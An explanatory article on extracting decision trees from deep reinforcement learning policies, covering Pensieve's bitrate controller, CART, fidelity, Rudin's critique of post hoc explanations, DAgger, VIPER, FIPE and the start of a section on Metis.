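# Decision trees and rules as explanations of deep reinforcement learning policies, and the Trustee method

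## Policies, decision trees and surrogate explanations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, training produces a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why it picks one action rather than another. One can instead collect many of the network's decisions, fit a small decision tree or a short list of rules that reproduces most of them, and study the tree or rules instead. Trustee, a method that Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) presented in *AI/ML for Network Security*, extracts such a tree from any trained model and adds a report for human experts. They designed it mainly for supervised security classifiers, and it can provide evidence of faults but cannot prove that a model has none.

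### States, actions and returns

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the standard terms. A *state* is the information about the situation at one moment, written as a list of feature values. An *action* is one of the choices available in that state. After each action, the environment gives a *reward*, a single number, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A *policy*, written π, assigns to every state either one action or a probability for each action. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, and training searches for a policy with the highest possible expected return. Many algorithms discount later rewards, maximising r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the factor γ is at most 1.

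Pensieve, the video controller described in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017), illustrates these terms. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks of a few seconds and stores each chunk at several bitrates. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but a bigger file. The player downloads the chunks into a buffer, and before each download Pensieve, a neural network, chooses the bitrate. Its state is the throughput and duration of each of the last eight chunk downloads, the size of the next chunk at every available bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the bitrate of the last chunk. The main test video had 48 chunks of about four seconds, each available at six bitrates (300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second, or kbps). For this video, the network takes 25 numbers as input and outputs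 a probability for each of six actions, one per bitrate.

The reward follows a score for quality of experience, or QoE. For a video of N chunks it is

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q(Rₙ) is the quality that the score credits to that bitrate, and Tₙ is the number of seconds for which playback stalls while chunk n downloads. The last sum penalises abrupt changes of quality. Mao and colleagues tried three versions. In the simplest, q is just the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3, so a second of frozen picture costs as much as a chunk at the top bitrate earns. They trained the network in a simulator that got through 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes, and they reported an average QoE 12% to 25% above the best earlier method.

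The problem is harder than choosing the best bitrate for one chunk, because each choice affects how much buffer is left for the next. Suppose the buffer holds 10 seconds, the last chunk came at 1,850 kbps, and throughput stays at 2,000 kbps. A four-second chunk at 4,300 kbps then takes 8.6 seconds to download. Playback drains 8.6 seconds from the buffer and the new chunk adds four, which leaves 5.4 seconds and causes no stall. The reward is 4.3 minus 2.45 for the jump in quality, or 1.85, the same as for another chunk at 1,850 kbps. But if the next chunk is also downloaded at 4,300 kbps, playback stalls for 3.2 seconds, and the reward for that chunk is 4.3 − 4.3 × 3.2, or about −9.5.

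Because immediate rewards can leave out later penalties, reinforcement learning uses two functions that account for future rewards. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the first action is a and the policy chooses every later action. Suppose the policy always picks 1,850 kbps, and the return covers only two chunks, without discounting. In the state above, V(s) is 1.85 + 1.85 = 3.70, and Q for the action 1,850 kbps is the same. Q for 4,300 kbps is 1.85 + (1.85 − 2.45) = 1.25, because the second chunk is penalised for the drop back in quality. The difference between Q(s, a) and V(s) is the *advantage* of the action, here −2.45. Pensieve's training algorithm estimates advantages and makes actions with positive advantages more likely.

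Choosing 4,300 kbps also left the buffer at 5.4 seconds, a state the dull policy would not have reached on the same network (its buffer would have been at 10.3 seconds). A policy's earlier actions help determine which states it faces later, which Mao and colleagues describe as cascading effects. Each policy therefore has its own *state distribution*, meaning how often each state occurs while that policy is in control. By contrast, an image classifier's answer for one picture does not change the next picture.

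Network operators need to debug a controller like this, run it on modest hardware and adjust it by hand when circumstances change. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* that operators doing these jobs need to know how inputs relate to outputs, rather than what single neurons do. An opaque controller is also hard to trust in a new environment and hard to defend against manipulated inputs, as Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Demystifying Deep Learning in Networking*.

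### How a decision tree works

Older bitrate controllers pose no such problem, because people wrote their rules. One that Mao and colleagues used for comparison chooses bitrates to keep the buffer above five seconds, and picks the highest bitrate once the buffer passes 15 seconds. A decision tree has much the same form, but an algorithm learns its rules from data. Each inner node compares one feature with a threshold. An input starts at the root, or top node, goes left if the feature is at or below the threshold and right if it is above, and continues until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer.

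The most common way to grow a tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman and others published in 1984. At each node CART tries every feature and every threshold, and it keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the manual page of a widely used Python library, gives the usual measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity:

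H = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)

with pₖ the share of class k in the group. A group with a single class has impurity 0. The score of a split is the average impurity of the two groups, weighted by their sizes, and the lowest score wins. CART then treats each group in the same way, until the groups are pure or too small or the tree has reached a maximum depth.

Here are ten invented states with the bitrate that a controller chose in each. A real state would have many more features.

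| State | Buffer (s) | Last throughput (Mbps) | Chosen bitrate (kbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.0 | 300 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 300 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 | 300 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 | 300 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.0 | 2,850 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.8 | 1,200 |
| 7 | 15 | 1.4 | 1,200 |
| 8 | 18 | 3.2 | 2,850 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.8 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 25 | 4.0 | 2,850 |

The shares of the three bitrates are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the impurity at the root is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.66. The best split on throughput lies between 2.5 and 3.0 Mbps. It leaves six states with impurity 0.5 and four with 0.375, a weighted score of 0.45. A split on the buffer between 7 and 11 seconds does better: four states that all have 300 kbps, and six with impurity 0.5, for a score of 0.30. CART therefore splits on the buffer first, with the threshold halfway, at 9 seconds. Within the remaining six states a throughput threshold of 2.4 Mbps separates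 the two bitrates perfectly, and the tree is complete with three leaves. Each path from the root to a leaf reads as a rule:

- If the buffer is at most 9 seconds, choose 300 kbps.
- If the buffer is above 9 seconds and throughput is at most 2.4 Mbps, choose 1,200 kbps.
- If the buffer is above 9 seconds and throughput is above 2.4 Mbps, choose 2,850 kbps.

On real data a tree can grow to hundreds of leaves, so CART first grows a large tree and then cuts it back (*pruning*). It scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty α for each leaf. In the small example, removing the throughput split would eliminate one leaf but misclassify three of the ten states, so pruning removes the split only if α is above 0.3.

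Some details of such rules are accidental. None of the ten states has a buffer between 7 and 11 seconds, so the controller might really change its behaviour at 7.5 or at 10.5, and the threshold of 9 is only a midpoint. CART is also greedy, taking the best split at each node without looking ahead. According to scikit-learn's manual, this does not guarantee the best tree overall, and a small change in the data can produce a completely different one. Two published trees for a textbook dataset on iris flowers differ in their first split. The three-leaf tree in Loh (2014), *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees*, splits first on petal length, at 2.45 cm, and gets 6 of 150 flowers wrong. The tree in scikit-learn's manual splits the same flowers first on petal width, at 0.80 cm. Both cuts separate the same species from the others, but a reader's idea of which feature matters most would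 depend on which tree they saw.

Loh describes two general causes. The first is masking, in which one of two strongly correlated features may keep the other out of the tree. Pensieve's inputs are prone to this because, for a chunk of a given size, the download time determines the throughput. The second is that the greedy search is biased towards features with many distinct values, because they offer more places to split. For example, the last bitrate has six possible values and therefore five possible splits, while buffer level is continuous and has many more.

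### Teachers, surrogates and fidelity

If the labels in the table come from a trained model rather than from the world, the tree is a *surrogate*, meaning a simpler model that copies the trained model's decisions. The trained model is called the *teacher*. Training one policy to reproduce another's decisions is called *imitation learning*, and it takes more care than fitting a tree to one fixed table.

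*Fidelity* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. If the three-leaf tree picks the teacher's bitrate in 92 of 100 fresh states, its fidelity on those states is 0.92. For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues use the F1-score, which combines, for each class, the share of the surrogate's assignments that match the teacher's and the share of the teacher's assignments that the surrogate reproduces. For numerical outputs, they use R-squared, the share of the variation in the teacher's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a faithful surrogate repeats the teacher's mistakes, which makes it useful for finding them.

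The share of actions on which a surrogate and the policy agree counts every disagreement equally, even though some do more harm than others. Meng and colleagues give the example that choosing a huge video chunk when the buffer is nearly empty causes a long stall, while choosing a slightly too large chunk in moderate conditions does little harm. Two surrogates with a fidelity of 0.92 can therefore have very different returns.

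### Explaining one decision or the whole model

A surrogate tree is a *global* explanation because it covers all of a model's decisions. Many of the best-known methods are *local* and explain one decision at a time. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes many altered copies of one input and runs the model on them. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), also gives each feature an importance value for a single prediction. LIME assumes that the model's decision boundary is roughly straight near the input and that features are independent. In *LEMNA*, Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) found these assumptions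 a bad fit for security tasks such as the analysis of program code. They replaced the single linear model with a mixture of several, and added a penalty term that groups neighbouring features.

Local explanations can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They found that it relied on words like "Posting", a header word that appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Such a word is a *shortcut*, an easy cue in the data that predicts the label without reflecting the task.

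A local explanation holds near its own input, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. For Pensieve, LIME might identify a short buffer as the main reason for choosing 300 kbps for one chunk. It would not give the buffer level at which the choice changes in general, or show whether the buffer still matters on a fast connection. Jacobs and colleagues add that the resulting picture of the policy depends on which decisions the analyst inspects. If a tree is faithful to the policy, the path that one state follows through it explains that decision, and all the paths together describe the policy.

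### Rudin's objection and the reply

The methods described so far explain a black box after training, or *post hoc*. The alternative is to train a readable model from the start. Both approaches are common in reinforcement learning. Saulières lists 34 works that fit surrogates to policies, 17 of them using decision trees, and 54 that learn an understandable policy directly.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) accepts only the second approach for such decisions. She argues that an explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, because it would then make the original model superfluous. A surrogate that agrees with the teacher 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so one can trust neither the explanation nor the model it explains. This objection is weaker when an operator has both models, since running them on the same state shows whether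 their outputs differ.

Rudin's stronger objection is that a surrogate can match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly and still use different features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict such a model's outputs fairly well from race, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model uses it. A fidelity score would not reveal the error. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, after fitting a linear model to it. She would rather call surrogates summaries of predictions than explanations, and she notes that anyone who relies on them has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

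Rudin also argues that black boxes aren't worth the trouble, because simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results and correct the data improved performance more.

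Jacobs and colleagues cite this criticism and answer it for their own field. They say that network data are so rich in meaning that people increasingly rely on trained black boxes to find the patterns that matter, and that replacing these with readable models is generally impractical. They see extracting trees as another way to reach Rudin's goal of models that their users fully understand. They also ask less of a surrogate than she assumes, since demonstrating one shortcut is enough to show that a model is untrustworthy, though failing to find any does not show that it is sound.

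The second half of this reply seems stronger than the first. If a tree serves only to raise suspicions, an analyst can test each one on the teacher itself, for instance by changing the suspect feature and watching the output, and a rule that rests on the wrong feature will fail that test. But such a rule can still hide the feature that the teacher uses, so some faults will go unnoticed. The claim that readable models are impractical may hold for raw traffic, but it is weaker for Pensieve, whose 25 inputs are the kind of structured, meaningful data that Rudin has in mind. Pensieve's lead of 12% to 25% doesn't show that trees would do worse, because Mao and colleagues measured it against hand-designed controllers, not trees trained for the task. And if a tree copied from Pensieve streamed video as well as Pensieve does, an operator could run the tree instead of the network.

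## How a tree is fitted to a policy

The simplest way to obtain a surrogate tree is to run the teacher, record its action in each state, and fit a tree to these records. This is known as behaviour cloning. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies it to neural networks that control a team of agents. The training data for each agent are 100,000 pairs from 1,000 episodes, each pairing a state of 50 features with the teacher's action. CART fits one tree per agent, with a depth limit of 15, and each tree has about 1,800 splits. Fidelity is measured on a separate set of 20,000 pairs, as the share in which the tree chooses the same action as the teacher.

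Such a score holds only for the states in that set. If those states come from episodes the teacher controlled, they follow the teacher's state distribution. Once the tree is in control, its choices lead to other states that may have few or no examples in the recording.

### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell examined this problem in a paper that most later work on surrogate policies builds on. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from an earlier result by two of its authors. Let T be the number of decisions in an episode, and let ε be the share of the teacher's states in which the surrogate picks a different action. Let each decision cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost of an episode. Then

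J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where π* is the teacher and π̂ the surrogate. Pensieve's main test video has 48 chunks, so T = 48. If a tree disagrees with Pensieve in 1% of the states that Pensieve visits, the extra cost can be as high as 48² × 0.01, or about 23 times the largest cost of a single decision. An episode in which everything goes wrong costs 48, so the bound allows the tree to lose almost half of what there is to lose.

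The square comes from multiplying the chance of a mistake by the number of decisions it can affect. The 1% is an average over 48 decisions, and in the worst case all the mistakes fall on the first decision. The tree then gets that decision wrong in 48 × 1% = 48% of sessions. If it never recovers, each of those sessions has a loss of 48, so the average loss over all sessions is 0.48 × 48, or about 23. Mistakes spread evenly over the session do less damage, but the average loss is still 0.01 × (48 + 47 + … + 1), or about 11.8, if the tree never recovers. Ross and Bagnell constructed a problem in which the worst case happens, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) notes that such a problem needs only three states.

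If each mistake affected only one step, the expected extra loss would be Tε = 0.48. Even then, if errors were independent, about 38% of 48-decision sessions (1 − 0.99⁴⁸) would contain at least one. Real errors tend to cluster in particular kinds of state, so they would be concentrated in fewer sessions.

In experiments by Ross and colleagues, controllers trained on recordings of a teacher often failed to recover from mistakes. In a kart-racing game, they trained a linear steering controller on recordings of a human driver, and it kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they recorded. The laps were much alike and contained few examples of how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., where the teacher was a planning program, the copy often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so the recordings never showed what to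 do right next to one.

Rule-based surrogates have the same problem. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) converts neural policies into lists of threshold rules. One of its tasks is LunarLander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land softly. The neural policy, which served as the teacher, had a return of 221. Rules fitted only to recordings of the teacher crashed the craft, with returns between −467 and −240. Finer thresholds raised agreement with the teacher on held-out states, but the craft still crashed.

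Later theory has qualified the quadratic penalty, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) summarises. With discrete states and actions, errors compound comparatively mildly, and Foster and others showed in 2024 that changing the loss function can be enough to remove the harmful dependence on T. In continuous control, such as steering a robot arm, errors in some problems grow exponentially, and no change to the learning procedure prevents it. Neither result helps someone who has a finished tree and knows only its mismatch rate on the teacher's states, because the T²ε bound is tight in that case.

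### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the teacher's answers in the states that the surrogate reaches. For a tree that copies Pensieve, the procedure would run like this:

1. Pensieve streams a batch of videos. Every state goes into a dataset with Pensieve's choice as the label, and CART fits a first tree.
2. The tree takes control of the player and streams another batch. Its choices now determine what happens to the buffer.
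3. For each state that the tree reached, Pensieve computes the bitrate it would have picked. The player ignores these answers, which serve only as labels.
4. The new pairs join the old ones, and CART fits a new tree to the whole dataset.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. The result is whichever tree does best in validation, which need not be the last.

The ten-state table in the previous section shows how this can correct a tree. The tree's buffer threshold of 9 seconds was only the midpoint of a gap in the data between 7 and 11 seconds. Suppose the tree, while in control, reaches a buffer of 9.5 seconds on a 1.5 Mbps connection and picks 1,200 kbps, but the teacher picks 300 kbps for that state. With this eleventh state in the table, CART moves the threshold to 10.25 seconds.

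The teacher can optionally make some of the decisions in the early rounds, when the tree is still bad and spends time in states that a better tree would never reach. In round i, the teacher makes each decision with probability βᵢ and the surrogate makes the rest, with βᵢ shrinking from round to round. Ross and colleagues found that this made little difference in the Mario game. Halving β each round gave an average distance of 3,030 per stage, compared with 2,980 when the surrogate made every decision after the first round.

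A surrogate with a low mismatch rate on its own states has a better bound. If ε now stands for that rate,

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The quantity u is the most that one wrong action by the surrogate can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode. If a wrong action adds at most one step's worth of cost, u is 1 and the extra cost in the example is at most 0.48, compared with 23 for plain copying. If it can add five steps' worth, the bound is 2.4. If it can add a whole episode's worth, u is 48 and the bound is 23 again. For bitrate control, u is probably nearer the low end of this range, because a teacher that takes over with a short buffer can refill it with a few low-bitrate chunks.

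The comparison of 23 with 0.48 assumes that ε is 1% in both cases, which slightly favors DAgger. The states the surrogate visits are more varied than the teacher's, so a tree of a given size may match the teacher less closely on them. DAgger's theory guarantees that one of the surrogates will do nearly as well on the states it visits as the best single surrogate of the permitted kind could do on all the states collected. If the permitted trees are too small to copy the teacher, more rounds won't help. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss function, a condition that decision trees do not meet.

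DAgger can improve a controller substantially. In the kart game, 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, produced a controller that never fell off the track. On LunarLander, Garrido-Merchán's most fine-grained rule lists reached a return of 155 with DAgger, well short of the teacher's 221. DAgger helps less on tasks where small errors tend to correct themselves. On one such task, Acrobot, where the controller has to swing up a two-link pendulum, plain copying did almost as well. A coarse surrogate can also perform poorly even with DAgger. On CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a list of nine rules agreed with the teacher in about 90% of held-out states but had a return of only about 210, against the teacher's 490.

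DAgger requires a teacher that can be queried at any time and an environment in which a bad surrogate can safely take control. Pensieve's simulator meets both requirements, but a live network might not. One alternative is to disturb the teacher's actions and record how it recovers. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, added random noise to the actions of a pole-balancing network, then fitted a tree of depth 7 to the recording. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. However, this was a student project on an easy task, and the noise may explain only part of the result because the tree also used a hand-made feature that combined the pole's angle with its speed. Because a tree's mistakes are systematic, random noise may also fail to lead the teacher into the states that those mistakes would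 reach.

### VIPER

DAgger counts every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that this makes trees much larger than necessary. This was a problem because they wanted trees small enough for formal verification.

They illustrate the problem with a row of states. In the version with 15 states on either side of the starting point and T = 48, an exit one step before the left end leads to a reward of 48. The state at the right end gives a slightly smaller reward, say 47.5. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A surrogate that always goes left agrees with the teacher in 15 of its 16 decisions, but it walks past the exit and earns nothing. A surrogate that always goes right disagrees in 15 of its 16 decisions and earns 47.5. Anyone who chose the surrogate with fewer mismatches would therefore pick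 the one that earns nothing.

Their method, VIPER, measures a mistake by the return it gives up. With V and Q the teacher's value functions, the loss in state s is

ℓ(s, π̂) = V(s) − Q(s, π̂(s))

The loss at a state is the drop in expected return if the surrogate chooses the action there and the teacher makes all later decisions. Bastani and colleagues prove that the average of this loss over the states the surrogate visits, multiplied by the number of steps in an episode, T, equals the teacher's return minus the surrogate's.

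CART cannot use this loss directly, because it depends on which wrong action the tree will pick, and there is no tree yet. VIPER therefore assumes the worst action and gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions a. Suppose that in one state V is 10 and the worst action has a Q of −30. The weight is 10 − (−30) = 40. In another state V is 12 and the worst action still has a Q of 11, so the weight is 1. What the tree does in the second state hardly matters, while a mistake in the first could be very expensive.

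The policy from the previous section that always picks 1,850 kbps also gives such weights, if the return again covers two chunks and throughput stays at 2,000 kbps. With 10 seconds in the buffer, V is 3.70. The worst choice is 300 kbps, which is penalised for two quality changes and has a Q of −0.95, so the weight is 4.65. With only 3 seconds in the buffer, V falls to 0.69, because even a chunk at 1,850 kbps stalls playback for 0.7 seconds. The worst choice is now 4,300 kbps, which stalls playback for 5.6 seconds and has a Q of −22.83, so the weight is about 23.5, five times as high.

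Apart from the weights, VIPER follows the DAgger loop. The teacher controls the first round and the latest tree controls each later one. The teacher labels all the states, and VIPER adds the new pairs to the earlier data. Before each fit, VIPER draws a new training set from the merged data, picking each pair with probability proportional to w(s). If the two states with weights 40 and 1 each occur once in the data, the first will appear about 40 times as often in the draw. CART then fits a tree to the draw. On average, this has the same effect as weighting CART's loss, but it doesn't require changing the algorithm.

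Weighting a state by the loss from its worst action can overstate how much a mistake there matters. Suppose the three actions in a state have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −30. The state gets a weight of 40, the gap between the best and worst values, even though a tree that confuses the first two actions loses only 0.1. The tree may then use some of its limited number of splits to distinguish two actions that are almost equally good.

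#### The guarantee

Bastani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the surrogates from N rounds satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_N + Õ(1)

The symbols have these meanings:

- J is again a total cost, here simply the expected return with a minus sign, and T is the number of decisions in an episode.
- ε_N is the lowest average weighted loss that any single surrogate of the permitted kind could reach on the states visited in all N rounds. The weighted loss in a state is zero if the surrogate agrees with the teacher and at least w(s) if it doesn't.
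- Õ(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.
- δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. N has to be of the order of ℓ_max² T² log(1/δ), where ℓ_max is the largest value that the weighted loss can take.

The factor u from DAgger's bound no longer appears, but Bastani and colleagues note that its effect remains inside ε_N. Suppose a surrogate is wrong 1% of the time and the loss for each mistake is exactly the state's weight, w(s). If all its mistakes fall in states with weight 1, its average weighted loss is 0.01, and over 48 decisions it loses at most 0.48 units of return. If they all fall in states with weight 40, the average is 0.4 and the limit is 19.2. The new bound is therefore better than DAgger's when the surrogate gets the critical states right, because DAgger's bound assumes every mistake causes the largest loss.

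The guarantee gives limited practical assurance. With ℓ_max = 40 and T = 48, the product ℓ_max²T² is about 3.7 million, and nobody fits that many trees. Bastani and colleagues ran 80 rounds for Pong. More importantly, the theorem is about a more general algorithm called Q-DAgger, which needs a loss function that is convex in the surrogate's parameters. A decision tree's loss is not convex, so VIPER's use of CART is a heuristic with no guarantee, and Bastani and colleagues present it as a heuristic. A tree's return therefore has to be measured by running the tree. Later papers sometimes overlook the missing guarantee. Garrido-Merchán, for instance, credits VIPER with a proven bound for the tree.

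#### How well the trees perform

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four tasks, including Atari Pong, a simplified version called Toy Pong that is played against a wall, and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. In Atari Pong, the trees received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of the screen image.

| Task | Teacher's return | Tree's return | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
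| Atari Pong | 21 (the maximum) | 21 | 769 |
| Toy Pong | 250 (the maximum) | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 (the maximum) | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

On Atari Pong, DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a return of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. VIPER's tree therefore had to be six times as large to gain the last point, and a reader who only wants to know how the policy works may prefer the smaller one. The cart-pole tree has a single split, which shows how simple that task is. Nobody could read the half-cheetah tree as a whole.

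Other groups have had mixed results. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) confirms that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but shows that they don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. In *DiPRL* (2026), VIPER's trees matched the teacher on CartPole but fell well short on harder tasks, scoring 164 against the teacher's 283 on LunarLander and 0.55 against 0.97 on DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with at most 1,024 leaves came close to their teachers on most tasks but had much lower returns on half-cheetah and a walking robot. The paper gives the limit on leaves as the likely reason, which fits with the earlier result, where the half-cheetah tree had 9,757 nodes and so almost 4,900 leaves. On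 LunarLander, the paper's trees did much better than their teacher, the opposite of the result in *DiPRL*, so the quality of the particular teacher evidently matters a lot.

It is also unclear how much the weighting helps outside Pong. Garrido-Merchán compared his rule lists with weighted and unweighted trees, both trained on the surrogate's own states. On CartPole, the unweighted trees beat his lists by 78.5 points and the weighted trees beat them by 76.2. On Acrobot, the margins were 15 and 14. The two kinds of tree performed almost equally well, though his weights differed slightly from VIPER's.

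### Teachers without a Q-function

*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends VIPER to teams of agents, points out that VIPER can take a teacher from any single-agent learning algorithm. However, VIPER's weights require Q-values. Some networks output these directly, including the one Bastani and colleagues used for Atari Pong, but Pensieve and many other controllers output only a probability for each action.

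For such teachers, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability, Q(s, a) = log π*(s, a). This comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random as well as for doing well. The best policy under this objective picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q, so the logarithm of a probability equals Q up to an additive constant that is the same for all actions in a state. If V is the value of the teacher's preferred action, the constant cancels, and the weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities. For a teacher trained in another way, the equation is an assumption, because its probabilities show how strongly training has come to favor an action, which need not be proportional to how much the choice affects future reward.

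Garrido-Merchán chose a different substitute for his comparison trees, whose teachers also lacked a Q-function. He weighted each state by the margin between the two highest logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. He calls the result VIPER but warns that it isn't a literal reproduction. The margin equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two highest probabilities, so the least likely action doesn't affect it.

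The two substitutes can rank the same states in opposite orders. Suppose that a teacher gives three actions the probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 in one state, and 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in another. The log ratio of the highest probability to the lowest gives weights of log 60 = 4.1 and log 18 = 2.9, so the first state counts for more. The margin between the two highest log probabilities gives 0.4 and 2.9, so the second state counts nearly seven times as much. The ratio emphasises states in which some action is very improbable, while the margin emphasises those in which one action is much more probable than any other. Two trees both called VIPER may therefore come from quite different training sets. Meng and colleagues also use VIPER's weighting in Metis, their system for network controllers.

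With a fast simulator, one can estimate Q by testing each action instead of using the substitutes. From each recorded state, the simulator runs every action once, and the teacher then chooses the bitrates for the rest of the video. For 100 videos, each with 48 chunks available at six bitrates, this requires about 780 hours of simulated playback. At the speed Mao and colleagues reported for Pensieve's simulator, it would take less than an hour and a half.

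### FIPE and the pull towards fidelity

In the row of states above, VIPER's loss favours the surrogate that always goes right. That surrogate controls very well but doesn't explain the teacher, which goes left. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* that existing methods in general pursue return, although their purpose is to describe the teacher, and that a surrogate's rules explain nothing in a state where it and the teacher choose differently. This criticism is slightly overstated for VIPER, which never penalises a tree for agreeing with the teacher. But where a small tree can't agree everywhere, VIPER's weights make it give up fidelity in the states where mistakes lose little return.

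Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

U − η(π(a|s) − π̃(a|s))²

U is the discounted return from the current step onwards, π(a|s) is the probability that the teacher picks action a in state s, π̃(a|s) is the same probability for the surrogate, and η sets the weight given to fidelity. In practice, Liu and colleagues use an approximate version. Teacher and surrogate share control while new data are collected, as in DAgger's optional refinement. The method fits one surrogate to the old data and another to the old and new data combined, then keeps the one with the higher penalised score. It maintains a ranked list of up to ten surrogates. After each round, a surrogate that does better in a short test moves up one place, and the worst is dropped if the list is full.

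The tests of FIPE used small battles in StarCraft II, including one with three marines on each side and one with eight on each side. Each result is an average over ten training runs, with 20 test battles per run.

| Surrogate | Win rate, 3 marines | Fidelity, 3 marines | Win rate, 8 marines | Fidelity, 8 marines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger, tree | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.228 | 0.767 |
| VIPER, tree | 0.778 | 0.660 | 0.007 | 0.765 |
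| FIPE, tree | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.240 | 0.791 |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 0.862 | 0.903 | 0.788 | 0.769 |

In the smaller battle, FIPE's trees were clearly more faithful than the others and won more often. VIPER had the lowest fidelity, as expected from the criticism. With eight marines, VIPER hardly ever won. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its weighting, which discards many examples that a surrogate needs for rare situations. FIPE differs from VIPER in both the penalty and how it selects surrogates, so we cannot tell from these figures alone how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

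Liu and colleagues also claim that the penalty does not reduce the return when there is enough data, because the surrogate converges to the teacher and the penalty vanishes. This can hold only if the surrogate can represent the teacher's policy. A tree small enough to read usually can't, and η then controls the trade-off between return and fidelity.

The results for eight marines also show that fidelity alone is not enough to judge a surrogate. All four surrogates matched the teacher in 77% to 79% of decisions, yet their win rates ranged from under 1% to 79%. The support vector machine, a classifier much harder to read than a small tree, won more than three times as often as FIPE's tree, although it was slightly less faithful.

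## Metis and PiTree: trees for network controllers

Two systems from overlapping groups of researchers, PiTree and Metis, convert Pensieve into a decision tree. PiTree came first and was meant to replace heavy bitrate controllers with something a phone can run. In Metis, Meng and colleagues also wanted network operators to read the tree and learn how the controller decides. A replacement only needs to earn about as much return as the teacher, however it decides, but a tree used as an explanation has to match the teacher's choices, preferably on the same grounds, and be small enough for a person to read.

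### How Metis builds a tree

Metis uses trees for what Meng and colleagues call local systems, which make decisions for one device or data flow using the information available there. Pensieve is a local system because it runs in a single viewer's video player. Meng and colleagues chose trees partly because hand-written controllers for local systems already consist of rules, such as buffer thresholds or "shortest job first". Trees can also represent complicated policies by adding splits, and they need little computation to run. A short program could be used instead of a tree, but somebody would have to design new building blocks for every system. Meng and colleagues concede that a tree cannot faithfully copy a network with internal memory.

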